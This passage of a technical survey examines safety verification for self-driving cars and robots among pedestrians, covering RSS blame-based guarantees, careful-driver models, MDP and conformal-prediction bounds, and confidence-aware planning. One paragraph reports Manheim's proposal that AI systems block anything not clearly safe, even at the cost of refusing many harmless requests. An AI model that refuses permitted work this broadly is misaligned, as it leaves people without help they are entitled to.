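Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, restates RSS in the terms that logicians use for programs. Each rule pairs a condition with a response. The condition must be something the car can check immediately from present positions and speeds, such as the safe distance. Hasuo requires safety, meaning that there is no collision if the condition holds and the car carries out the response. He also requires responsibility, meaning that the car keeps to the five RSS rules while it carries out the response.

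The safety proof for one car assumes that the other cars behave responsibly. The responsibility proof shows that this car does so too, which lets the others make the same assumption about it. Software engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and they use it when they can verify every component. On the road they can verify only the automated cars, so the safety proof relies on an assumption about human drivers that no verifier can check.

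The safety proof establishes an ordinary theorem about speeds and distances, but the responsibility proof can't be as rigorous because the five rules are informal. Hasuo describes his own version for the single-lane case as an informal argument. In his argument, the first and fifth rules follow from the safety theorem, and the other three don't apply to two cars in one lane.

Hasuo also excludes some physically possible behaviour, such as a front car stopping dead because a comet hits it. He argues that nobody would hold the following car responsible, and points out that the same reasoning excludes a reckless cut-in. But leaving out comets adds practically nothing to δ, the probability that somebody leaves the envelope, whereas reckless cut-ins are common. An envelope based on blame can therefore omit common events as easily as rare ones, and readers cannot tell from the proof which kind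 the modeller has left out.

The proof also covers only the situations for which somebody has written a rule. Each scenario, such as following, merging or crossing, needs its own condition, response and proof, and there are many scenarios. Hasuo suggests putting the existing rules in a supervisor much like Pek's safety layer, which takes over with the proper response when the last condition that still holds is about to fail. In situations without a rule, the main driving software operates without this guarantee.

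### Who chooses the numbers

A car can't determine how hard the vehicle in front is able to brake, so the model has to assume a value. A higher value makes the proof hold in more real situations but also makes the car keep a longer following distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should therefore set the parameters, because the values determine what each driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. They would allow different values for robots, which react faster, and for wet or icy roads.

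Physics doesn't determine the parameter values. Hasuo gives an example from a study of car-following, with a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. At 30 m/s this gives a safe distance of 70 m. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a response time of 0.6 s, acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² and 8 m/s², which gives 53 m. The second distance is shorter, despite the slower response and harder acceleration, because the model has the rear car braking at 6 m/s² in an emergency. That value came from a German rule of thumb called *halber Tacho* ("half the speedometer"), under which a driver at 100 km/h should keep 50 m. At 30 m/s the rule gives 54 m, so with these values the formula closely reproduces a driving custom.

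Other parts of the model divide duties between drivers. When two cars meet head-on in a lane, the formula assumes that the one driving the wrong way will brake harder, since the other has a right to be there. The division is fair, but a frightened driver who has strayed into the wrong lane may not brake harder than anyone else.

Weast (2020), writing for Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time, says in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that the RSS parameters should follow local expectations, because a distance considered safe in Germany may not be considered safe in Italy. He argues that a car that had to guarantee never hitting the one ahead would have to assume that every car brakes as hard as a race car. The resulting gaps would be safe, but they would slow traffic and annoy everyone else.

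In 2022 the IEEE issued a standard, IEEE 2846-2022, on the assumptions that automated vehicles make about other road users. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) explains that, for each kind of situation, the standard identifies the movements of other road users that could bring them closer to the automated car, and the designer must set a limit on each. If the car is following another, the only relevant movement is the front vehicle's braking. If it is driving alongside another road user, the designer needs limits on sideways speed and sideways acceleration, among others.

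The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The definition does not specify a minimum rate, so a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² once in a million encounters could qualify, given enough data to measure it. Whether the model must include such braking is then a decision about how much risk to accept, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to make.

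### How the assumptions fare on real roads

Certad and colleagues tried to get the limits from the uniD dataset, almost three hours of weekday drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen. The dataset contains 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, picked out the situations that the standard describes, and stored how the people around it moved. The largest value it found became the limit.

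In the 328 cases with a vehicle ahead, the hardest braking was 2.0 m/s², a quarter of the value in the RSS examples above. If a car at 50 km/h assumed that the vehicle ahead would never brake harder than this, it would need a gap of about 1.7 m, with the same response time and brakes as before, compared with 19 m if it assumed 8 m/s². (The 1.7 m is calculated directly from the cars' motion, because the proof of the RSS formula assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one.) Drivers wouldn't follow that closely, because they know the car ahead might make an emergency stop even if they haven't seen one recently.

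If encounters are independent and come from the same kind of traffic, each of 329 is equally likely to contain the hardest braking. The next encounter therefore has a 1 in 329 chance, or 0.3 per cent, of exceeding a limit set at the hardest braking in the first 328. Over ten thousand encounters, that would be about thirty exits from the envelope. Recording twice as many encounters would only roughly halve the rate.

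The largest observed value can also be too high. Among 1,464 pedestrians crossing without a crosswalk, the program found a maximum acceleration of 6.45 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt, so the Aachen figure is almost certainly a tracking error.

A third problem comes from how the program sorts cases. In 4,416 cases of pedestrians alongside the road, the fastest sideways speed was 0.22 m/s. But this group consists of people whose paths aren't expected to cross the car's, and somebody who begins to cross belongs to a different group with different limits. A car that applied the 0.22 m/s figure to everyone on the pavement would therefore be assuming that nobody steps off.

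Many human drivers also keep shorter distances than the rules require. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) scores drivers' compliance with a safe-distance traffic rule, which differs from the RSS formula, at 14.3 million data points in Waymo recordings. Slightly over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly. The others broke it, mostly by a little, and the overall compliance score was 0.867 out of 1. Some of the worst scores came from data errors, such as overlapping vehicles. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses the RSS distance to search the highD drone recordings of German motorways for pairs of cars that started at a safe distance and then fell below it.

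These violations matter more to some parts of RSS than to others. An automated car's guarantee against hitting the car ahead depends on how hard that car brakes, so it still holds if the driver ahead is tailgating. But the rule for hidden obstacles assumes that driver keeps a safe distance. A driver who doesn't may swerve and reveal a stationary vehicle too late. Tailgating also makes false alarms dangerous. Weast says that braking for an object that isn't there won't cause a crash as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. If nearly half of drivers bend the rule, that condition will often fail, although under RSS any resulting crash is the tailgater's fault.

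### A careful driver in a UN regulation

Regulators have also specified how a good driver would respond to others. In Europe, UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane-keeping to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver, and it provides two computer models of this driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable. It gives no sources for the values in the first model, though a document from the Japanese carmakers' association supplies some background.

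In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years. In each, a slower car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the data, kept the car at constant speed and let a model take over. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

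The first model treats a neighbouring car as changing lane once it is more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its own lane. After 1.15 s, the model brakes hard if the time to collision is under 2 s. It did not brake in four of the events, none of which ended in a crash. In the other 34, it braked later than the human driver 27 times, with a median delay of half a second, and crashed in three. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly, and the model's reaction time is the same regardless of urgency.

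The second model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk. It didn't crash, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five. Once it braked for a car two lanes away.

The comparison favours the humans, since a near-crash by definition ends without a collision. Olleja and colleagues reply that only 3 of their initial 685 events were crashes, so leaving those out can't have changed much. They also think their drivers were average or slightly worse than average, and two thirds of them were under 35. On the other hand, the sample excluded drivers annotators had marked as distracted. Three crashes are too few for a reliable crash rate, but the late braking appears in most of the events and is statistically clear.

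An error in the model of a careful driver affects which crashes people blame on an automated car. If the modelled driver reacts too slowly, a crash that most people would have avoided counts as unpreventable, and an automated car that crashes the same way can still pass the test. If the modelled driver is too cautious, carmakers have to meet a standard that no human meets.

### Harm that is nobody's fault

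The main objection to RSS as a safety guarantee is that whether the car was to blame makes little difference to the person who gets hurt. Under RSS, a road user who leaves the envelope of assumed behaviour is breaking a rule, so a crash that follows is somebody else's responsibility and does not count against the car's specification. Assigning responsibility this way does not make such crashes less frequent.

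David Manheim defends this change in a post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. He proposes building a provably safe car in layers, with verified basic software at the bottom, measured failure rates for the sensors above it, and RSS for the driving. Because neural networks do the driving and nobody can verify them, simple provable code would block any command that broke the rules. He compares the result to a defensive driver, whom people call safe even though someone else could crash into her. He thinks safety among many agents means guaranteeing that one agent's behaviour doesn't cause harm.

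Manheim first wrote that cars following RSS would only *have* accidents if their sensors were wrong. One commenter called this an obvious falsehood, citing slippery roads, misread road layouts and pedestrians who have never heard of RSS. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning that the proof of safety depends on its assumptions, and Manheim put it in his title.

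The same commenter had also claimed that a car could drive "extremely recklessly" near pedestrians without breaking RSS. Manheim answered with a passage from the RSS paper about residential streets, where pedestrians have priority. A car there must be able to stay at least 50 cm from a person who is standing still. The 50 cm comes from assuming that she accelerates for half a second at 2 m/s² and then slows down at the same rate, so if she is standing 1 m from the car's path, the car satisfies the rule at any speed. The proof in the previous section, which covered everything she could physically do, allowed the car no speed at all at that distance if she could reach 2.5 m/s. RSS lets the car move by assuming that she will stop. Speed limits still apply, and the fifth rule requires the car to brake or swerve if it can. But the commenter is right on this point, because at a normal city speed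 the car can't stop in the time she takes to cover one metre.

Blame can also be harder to assign than the formulas suggest. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on a patch of oil. It could be the saboteur who poured it, a lorry driver whose load tipped over, or a city that didn't clean the road. RSS classifies some movements as reasonable and others as not, which works for cars and pedestrians on set paths but doesn't cover oil. The same commenter worried about incentives, since a company that sells automated cars gains if it can prove that an accident was someone else's fault. Hasuo presents this as a benefit, because unclear liability is a serious burden for manufacturers and RSS defines the limits of their responsibility.

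Manheim's best reply is that if a system is safe only when no harm can happen near it, then the only safe AI is "a universal dictator" with enough power to control every outcome. Human drivers can't avoid everyone who jumps out from behind a parked van, and nobody calls them unsafe for it. This is a good argument against demanding zero harm, but regulators rarely demand that. They can ask how much harm to expect, and the answer depends on how often the assumptions fail, which no proof provides. Dietterich, who believes that safety in an open world can't be proved at all, proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. For RSS, that would mean publishing, next to each theorem, how often front cars brake harder than *B* and how often people step off the kerb, in the places where the car will drive.

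Manheim acknowledges that the defence is weaker outside traffic. A rule against causing harm would allow an AI system to explain how to make a biological weapon, since the direct harm would come from the person who built and used it. He suggests borrowing from criminal law, where helping with such an attack is already an offence, and blocking anything that isn't clearly safe, even if that means refusing many harmless requests. For the risk that an AI system acts on its own against people's wishes, he thinks human law is a poor guide and that someone would first have to work out what responsible behaviour means.

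## Assigning probabilities to behaviour

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) proofs do not account for how often people break the rules. A behavioural model adds that frequency to the world model, so the verifier can calculate a probability of harm.

### A person inside a Markov decision process

The standard tool is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a function that gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and each action available there. The system picks the action, and the behavioural model of the person gives the probabilities of what follows. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

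Suppose a delivery robot meets someone in a hospital corridor. The model has four states: Apart, Close, Passed and Collision. The percentages are only for illustration.

| State | Robot's action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Apart | Drive on | She steps aside (90%, Passed) or keeps coming (10%, Close) |
| Apart | Slow down | She steps aside (95%, Passed) or keeps coming (5%, Close) |
| Close | Swerve | They miss each other (96%, Passed) or touch (4%, Collision) |
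| Close | Brake | She backs off (99%, Apart) or walks into the robot (1%, Collision) |

Let *V* be the highest probability of ever reaching Collision, whatever the robot chooses. It is 1 in Collision and 0 in Passed. For the other two states:

*V*(Apart) = max { 0.10 × *V*(Close), 0.05 × *V*(Close) }

*V*(Close) = max { 0.04, 0.01 + 0.99 × *V*(Apart) }

A probabilistic model checker, such as Storm or PRISM, can solve these equations by starting with zeros and updating the values until they stop changing. Here *V*(Close) is 0.04 and *V*(Apart) is 0.004, so the worst policy, which is to drive on and then swerve, ends in a collision 0.4 per cent of the time. If we replace each "max" with "min", the best policy is to slow down and then brake, and the probability of a collision falls to about 0.05 per cent.

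The maximum is an upper bound for any software that chooses among these actions, so a verifier can use it without understanding the planner. Computing the minimum also produces a policy that achieves it, which the designer could install. If the robot could also wait in Apart forever, the minimum would be zero, but the policy would be useless because the robot might never arrive. Designers therefore usually maximise the probability of arriving without a collision.

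### Noisily rational people

A modeller can fill in such a table by counting what people did. For situations nobody has recorded, she can derive the odds from what people want. The *noisily rational* model does this with the formula

*P*(*a*) = exp(*β* × *Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *Q*(*a*′))

where *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a* to the person, and the sum runs over all her possible actions. The number *β* measures how reliably she picks the best one. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she almost always takes the action with the highest value. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) models people walking near a robot this way. It treats value as a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from others, and learns the weights from recorded walks.

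Suppose stepping aside has value 0 and walking into the robot's path has value −3. The probability that a person walks into its path is then 4.7 per cent at *β* = 1, 0.25 per cent at *β* = 2 and 0.012 per cent at *β* = 3. Modellers fit *β* mostly to ordinary choices, then use the formula to extrapolate to bad ones. If the true *β* is 2.7 but the estimate is 3, the bad act is about two and a half times as likely as the proof assumes. The model also treats every bad act as a slip by somebody who knows the situation. A person who hasn't seen the robot sees no reason to step aside, so these values are wrong for her, and changing *β* will not generally correct that.

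In *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2018) turned a model of this type into an MDP. The model came from experiments in which people in a virtual environment followed a pavement, avoided obstacles and picked up litter. They left the person's behaviour nondeterministic where data were missing, or where two obstacles were equally close and the model didn't determine which one mattered. The result is a game in which the robot chooses its moves and an opponent resolves each of these cases in the way that is worst for the robot. The robot moves first, so its plan can't rely on knowing the person's next step.

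They also computed what a robot could achieve on a small grid, after removing the open cases to simplify the problem. One plan had a 92 per cent probability of reaching the other side without a crash within 10 steps, and 93 per cent within 30 steps. For another plan, the probabilities were 90 and 99 per cent. The second plan was therefore slightly less likely to succeed within 10 steps, but its chance of failing within 30 steps was 1 per cent instead of 7 per cent. This trade-off would be hard to find by trial and error.

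The same analysis exposed problems in the model of the person. The simulated walkers wandered in wavy lines, because the model rewarded them for visiting waypoints but didn't penalise walking in circles. They also often left the grid, because the model took no account of its edges. Junges and colleagues think it quite likely that the model contains behaviour that contradicts the original observations, and they describe the assumptions of a single *β* and no memory as rough estimates. The 99 per cent figure is therefore correct for the simulated walkers but may not hold for real ones. Problem size is also a limitation, since solving the full game on an 11-by-11 grid took 70 hours with one of their methods.

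### Verifying against recorded drivers

In an earlier study, *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues fitted their model to individual drivers. They recorded people on four courses in a driving simulator while a Kinect camera tracked their arms and a phone app distracted them with prompts to answer calls and texts. Software sorted the recordings into 150 typical situations by the road ahead and the driver's posture, and kept the steering from the next 1.2 seconds of each.

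A vehicle model converted the steering into paths, and the researchers used the fractions that ended in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road as transition probabilities. They linked situations together into a Markov chain for a stretch of road with a right turn and a left turn, and computed the highest probability that the driver would leave the road. A Markov chain has no actions to choose, so this maximum is taken over the possible errors in the transition probabilities rather than over policies.

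In the study's model, drivers were more likely to leave the road when distracted, and an obstacle raised the risk for all three drivers. The model also reflected personal habits, since one driver often ended up in the left lane and another rarely braked. The risk rankings are sensible, but the study doesn't compare its computed probabilities with how often the same people left the road on new drives. A safety proof would need that comparison.

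*Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) finds the smallest set of states that a human-driven car is likely to enter, up to a chosen probability. This gives precise predictions, but a sudden swerve would probably be discarded as an outlier. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) bases driver assistance on a psychological theory of how drivers think.

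*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) starts from a driver model written in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought, and learns a much smaller state machine that imitates it. With four levels of following distance, the machine has 13 states and 52 transitions, few enough for a person to read. The machine is deterministic, and the learning algorithm checks only a sample of cases to see whether it matches the ACT-R model. This does not show whether the ACT-R model matches real drivers. Researchers have also used Markov chains to model slower decisions. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) fits a simple Markov chain to how the amount of autonomy users want their car to have changes during a journey.

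### How much data a small probability needs

Probabilistic model checking began with randomised algorithms for computer networks, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) recount in *Probabilistic Model Checking*. The programmer of such an algorithm knows the probability of each random choice because she wrote it into the code, but the probabilities in a model of human behaviour are all estimates.

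The first section used the rule that *n* independent encounters without a harmful act support a 95 per cent upper bound of roughly 3/*n* on the probability *p* of such an act in each encounter. The chance of seeing no harmful act in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n* because ln 20 is about 3. A bound of one in a million therefore needs about three million encounters without a harmful act.

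Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that test driving can't establish safety. Human driving causes about one fatality per million hours, and they think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, or one fatality per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. A car that exactly met the target would have a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a fatality, so by the 3/*n* rule, 95 per cent confidence would require 90 billion miles without one. They add that changing a single line of the planning code would restart the count, and that miles on empty roads are weak evidence of safety.

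A behavioural model appears to offer a way round this. In the corridor example, observers can separately estimate how often people keep coming and how often they touch the robot when it swerves, without waiting for collisions. If each step has a probability of one in a thousand, the product is one in a million, and tens of thousands of observations of each step would be enough to estimate it reasonably well.

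The shortcut depends on the Markov assumption that what a person does at close range is unrelated to what she did earlier. Suppose that one person in a thousand is looking at her phone and ignores the robot both at a distance and close up, while everybody else always notices it. Averaged over everyone, the frequency of ignoring the robot is one in a thousand at each step, so the computed collision rate is one in a million. The true rate is one in a thousand. The modeller can fix this by adding a "distracted" state, as Sadigh and colleagues did, but only for causes that the modeller has thought of and the robot can detect.

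### Intervals and ambiguity sets

Modellers can handle estimation error more systematically by giving each transition probability as an interval that should contain the true value, rather than as a single number. The model checker then computes the worst result over all distributions the intervals allow. This model is called an interval MDP, and each set of allowed distributions is an ambiguity set. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the worst result is a valid bound despite the estimation errors.

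Volk and colleagues illustrate the effect of small uncertainties in probabilities with Orchard, a children's board game. The players throw a die and try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. One face lets them choose which fruit to pick, and another moves the raven. With a fair die, the best strategy wins 63 per cent of the time. If the probability of each face can lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of being exactly 6/36, the best strategy wins 43 per cent of the time in the worst case and 80 per cent in the most favourable. This uncertainty about the die affects the chance of winning far more than the players' strategy does.

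Estimating a probability of 1/6 to within 1/36 takes about 700 throws at 95 per cent confidence, and halving the error takes four times as many. A behavioural model needs data like this for every state and action, and errors compound along a path. If the 10 per cent in the corridor example could be as high as 20, and the 4 per cent as high as 8, the worst-case risk of a collision rises from 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. A hospital that allows a collision risk of at most 1 per cent would then have to reject the robot, even though the true risk may be well below that limit.

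Part of this pessimism comes from letting every probability take its most harmful value at once. Sadigh and colleagues compared plain intervals with *likelihood sets*, which contain the distributions that explain the recorded data well enough and so exclude some unlikely combinations. Point estimates gave risks so low that the researchers thought they might be too optimistic for judging threats. Intervals gave much higher risks, and likelihood sets gave risks in between.

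A poorly chosen interval can also hide a shortage of data. At what they call a 95 per cent confidence level, Sadigh and colleagues use intervals that run from 0.95 to 1.05 times the measured frequency, regardless of how many drives produced it. If no recorded path left the road in some situation, the interval runs from zero to zero, and the checker treats leaving the road as impossible. A statistically valid interval for an event with no occurrences in *n* cases runs from zero to about 3/*n*. With a thousand cases the upper end is 0.3 per cent, so a proof that needs a bound of one in a million would require more data.

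### Regions from past errors

Conformal prediction, which the first section introduced, avoids transition probabilities altogether. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* sets out the procedure for pedestrians. The researchers run the forecaster, a neural network, on recorded walks that they kept out of its training. For each of these *calibration* cases they measure the distance between the forecast and the person's actual position. They sort the *k* errors from smallest to largest and, for a permitted failure rate *δ*, take the error in position

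*p* = ⌈(*k* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and *δ* at 5 per cent, that is the 95th smallest error. A circle of this radius around the next forecast will contain the person at least 95 per cent of the time.

The reason is *exchangeability*, which means that the new walk and the recorded ones were equally likely to come in any order. The new error is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, and in 95 of those ranks it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. This argument doesn't depend on how people move or how good the forecaster is, although a bad forecaster produces bigger circles.

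With 99 calibration cases and *δ* at 1 per cent, the rule picks the largest error. For any smaller *δ* it would need a 100th error, which does not exist, so the method sets the radius to infinity. A finite circle therefore needs at least 1/*δ* − 1 cases, or 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million. Covering a whole path takes more cases because the method divides *δ* among the time steps. For 20 steps, a one-in-a-million guarantee needs about 20 million.

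*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* tested the method with an allowed failure rate of 5 per cent. The test simulated a scene with three pedestrians, using 2,000 walks for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. In 498 of the 500 test cases (99.6 per cent), the circles contained all the pedestrians throughout. Dividing *δ* among the steps makes the circles larger than necessary. The robot recovers some efficiency by updating its forecasts as it moves, which lowered its average cost (a measure of speed and distance) from 414 to 367.

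In a second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and came closer to them than the set distance in one of 100 runs. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't strictly cover this controller. The researchers had only 1,500 calibration walks, so they calculated the circles for 30 time steps, although each run lasted 60. They also used the smallest radius for each look-ahead time and let the planner relax the distance rule when no plan could satisfy it. A 5 per cent chance of getting too close at each crossing would also be far too high for a real street.

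The 95 per cent is also an average over all pedestrians. If 2 per cent of them are children, and every circle drawn for a child misses, the overall rate can still exceed 95 per cent. The guarantee assumes that the robot doesn't affect how people walk, which a later section discusses. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds on the method by using conformal regions to construct shields while a robot plans, and *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planning methods.

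### Predicting individual choices

Better models of people might make these probabilities more accurate, and Centaur is an ambitious recent attempt at one. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), published in *Nature*, describes fine-tuning a large language model on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it generalised to new kinds of task.

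A verifier can't use a network of this size as an MDP, but the network might help people write a smaller model. In one task, participants chose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. Centaur's developers examined the choices that it predicted well and a simpler model got wrong, and used them to design a short, readable rule that predicted as accurately as Centaur. This is a promising route for verification, though the evidence comes from one laboratory task, which is very different from a busy street.

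Critics dispute whether Centaur's predictions show how people think. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition", and notes that its developers toned down their claim to a unified model of cognition before publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur does remarkably well on its developers' own benchmark but raises theoretical objections to treating this as evidence about how the mind works. A safety engineer may need only accurate predictions, but the objection still matters to her in situations that no experiment has covered, because she has less reason to trust a model there if it has learned patterns of behaviour without their causes.

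Even excellent average accuracy would leave the probabilities of rare acts uncertain. Suppose people do something dangerous once in a million choices, and a model gives it a probability of one in a billion. Researchers commonly score such models by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what people actually did. Guessing between two equally likely options lowers this score by 0.69 per choice, while the thousandfold error lowers it by about 0.000006. No benchmark would detect so small a difference, and a model with the error could outscore one without it by predicting everyday choices slightly better. A safety proof that used the model would understate the risk from that act by a factor of a thousand.

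To find such errors, researchers would have to test the model on dangerous acts. Psychology experiments contain few of these, since participants choose among options that an experimenter has judged safe. Records of crashes and near-crashes are a better source, but researchers also need records of uneventful encounters to calculate the rate of dangerous acts.

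## Widening the assumption when a person stops fitting the model

A behavioural model describes people in general, but a robot can watch the person in front of it and check whether the model fits her. If it does, the robot can plan with the model's narrow forecast. If it doesn't, the robot can widen the forecast towards her full reachable set. The behavioural envelope then changes from moment to moment, and the robot has to be more cautious only around people who behave unexpectedly.

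### Measuring how well the model fits

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea for a small quadcopter in a room where someone is walking. They model her as noisily rational and wanting to reach a known place by a short route. Suppose she is 5 m from that place and takes steps of half a metre. At *β* = 10, a step sideways is about 190 times less likely than a step straight ahead. At *β* = 0.05 it is only 3 per cent less likely, so the model predicts that she might go almost anywhere.

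Fisac and colleagues use *β* to measure how well the model explains her, not how rational she is. Someone who walks round a coffee spill is being perfectly sensible, but if the robot's map doesn't show the spill, her path looks very unlikely at a high *β*. The software keeps a probability for each of about ten values of *β* and updates them with Bayes' rule after every step it observes:

new probability of *β* ∝ old probability of *β* × probability of the observed step at that *β*

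To see how fast this works, suppose there are only two possibilities: the model fits her or it doesn't. The software starts with a probability of 0.9 that it fits. She then does something that has a likelihood of 0.02 if the model fits and 0.2 if it doesn't. The products are 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020, so the probability that the model fits falls to 0.018/0.038, or about 0.47. A second act of the same kind brings it down to about 0.08. At ten observations a second, the warning takes about 0.2 s, and a proof has to cover whatever she does in that time. More initial trust makes it slower:

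| Starting probability that the model fits | After one odd act | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

There will also be false alarms. Someone who fits the model still produces such an act in one observation out of 50. If observations were independent, she would produce two in a row about once every four minutes. But they aren't independent, because a single sidestep lasts several observations, and the update still counts each one as fresh evidence. The real false alarm rate has to be measured from recordings.

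### From a wider forecast to a flight plan

The software forecasts where she could be at each future moment, weighting the forecasts for different values of *β* by their current probabilities. When the high values lose probability, the forecast spreads out.

Fisac and colleagues plan for the worst case in the quadcopter's own motion. Wind and inertia push it off its planned path, so they use a method called FaSTrack, which solves a game where the quadcopter has to follow the hardest path a planner could set, in the worst wind the model allows. This gives a box around the planned position and a controller that keeps the quadcopter inside it. The planner then adds up the forecast probability that the person will be close enough to touch anything in the box, and rejects any point on the path where this exceeds 1 per cent.

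That 1 per cent applies to each moment separately. If ten moments on a path each carry a 1 per cent risk, the risk for the whole path could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. Fisac and colleagues take the highest risk at any single moment as the risk for the whole path. They acknowledge that this is optimistic but argue that constant replanning compensates for it. The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), claims only that paths are collision-free with the chosen probability "to a good approximation".

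The widest forecast also covers less than the reachable set. When *β* is close to zero, the model treats every direction as about equally likely at each step, and random steps mostly cancel out. Over 2 s, in four steps of half a second, the chance that she keeps within 15 degrees of one particular direction is (1/12)⁴, or about one in 20,000. A person who walks straight towards the quadcopter's route keeps to one direction like this, and the planner could ignore her because the probability is far below 1 per cent. The forecast would include her path as she came closer, but a worst-case set would have included it from the start.

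### Trials with people

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew to a target. They compared their method with two planners that kept *β* fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three planners did about equally well. When people had to walk round a spill the robot didn't know about, the adaptive planner nearly always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while both fixed planners came closer to the person. The planner with *β* = 0.05 was supposed to be the cautious one, so its result is surprising, but the random-walk forecast may explain it. When people visited two known goals and then returned to a place that wasn't on the robot's list, the three planners kept similar distances, and the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

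These results are good evidence that tracking how well a person fits the model helps. But like Pek's test on recorded traffic, the replays couldn't show how people react to the machine, and Fisac and colleagues explicitly assume that people don't react to it.

In *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018), Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues flew two real quadcopters around two people and simulated five robots among ten pedestrians. Their model treats each person as if the others weren't there. When the two people stepped round each other, their movements stopped fitting the model, the forecasts widened, and the quadcopters gave them more room. A falling *β* can therefore make up for an effect that the modeller left out on purpose, but only after the effect shows in people's movements.

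*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster version, which simulates 8,192 possible walks at once on a graphics processor and produces about 125 forecasts a second for one person. A robot using it drove among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room, averaging 0.7 m/s with one planner and reaching 1.1 m/s with another.

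Lu and colleagues report near-misses, which they put down to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real people. They also found the robot too conservative in groups, because the forecasts filled most of the free floor, a milder form of the freezing robot problem. So they ruled out fast movement by anyone the camera saw standing still. The formula gives fast steps by such a person a value of minus infinity, so their probability stays practically zero however low the confidence *β* falls. A pedestrian who is standing at the kerb and suddenly runs is therefore outside the forecast envelope, and the monitor can only respond once she is moving.

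### Dropping only the very unlikely

In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) stay closer to worst-case verification. They use the behavioural model only to discard actions whose likelihood is below a cut-off. They treat all the remaining actions as equally possible and compute the set of places the person could reach with them. The calculation also tracks how each step would change the robot's estimate of her goal, since that affects which actions count as likely next.

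Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to be heading for either of two goals, one 45 degrees to her left and the other 45 degrees to her right. In their example, her direction varies around the line to the goal with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The probability density is then 0.31 per radian for walking straight ahead and 0.006 for turning back. A cut-off of 0.1 keeps every direction within about 107 degrees of straight ahead, which gives a wide fan instead of a full circle.

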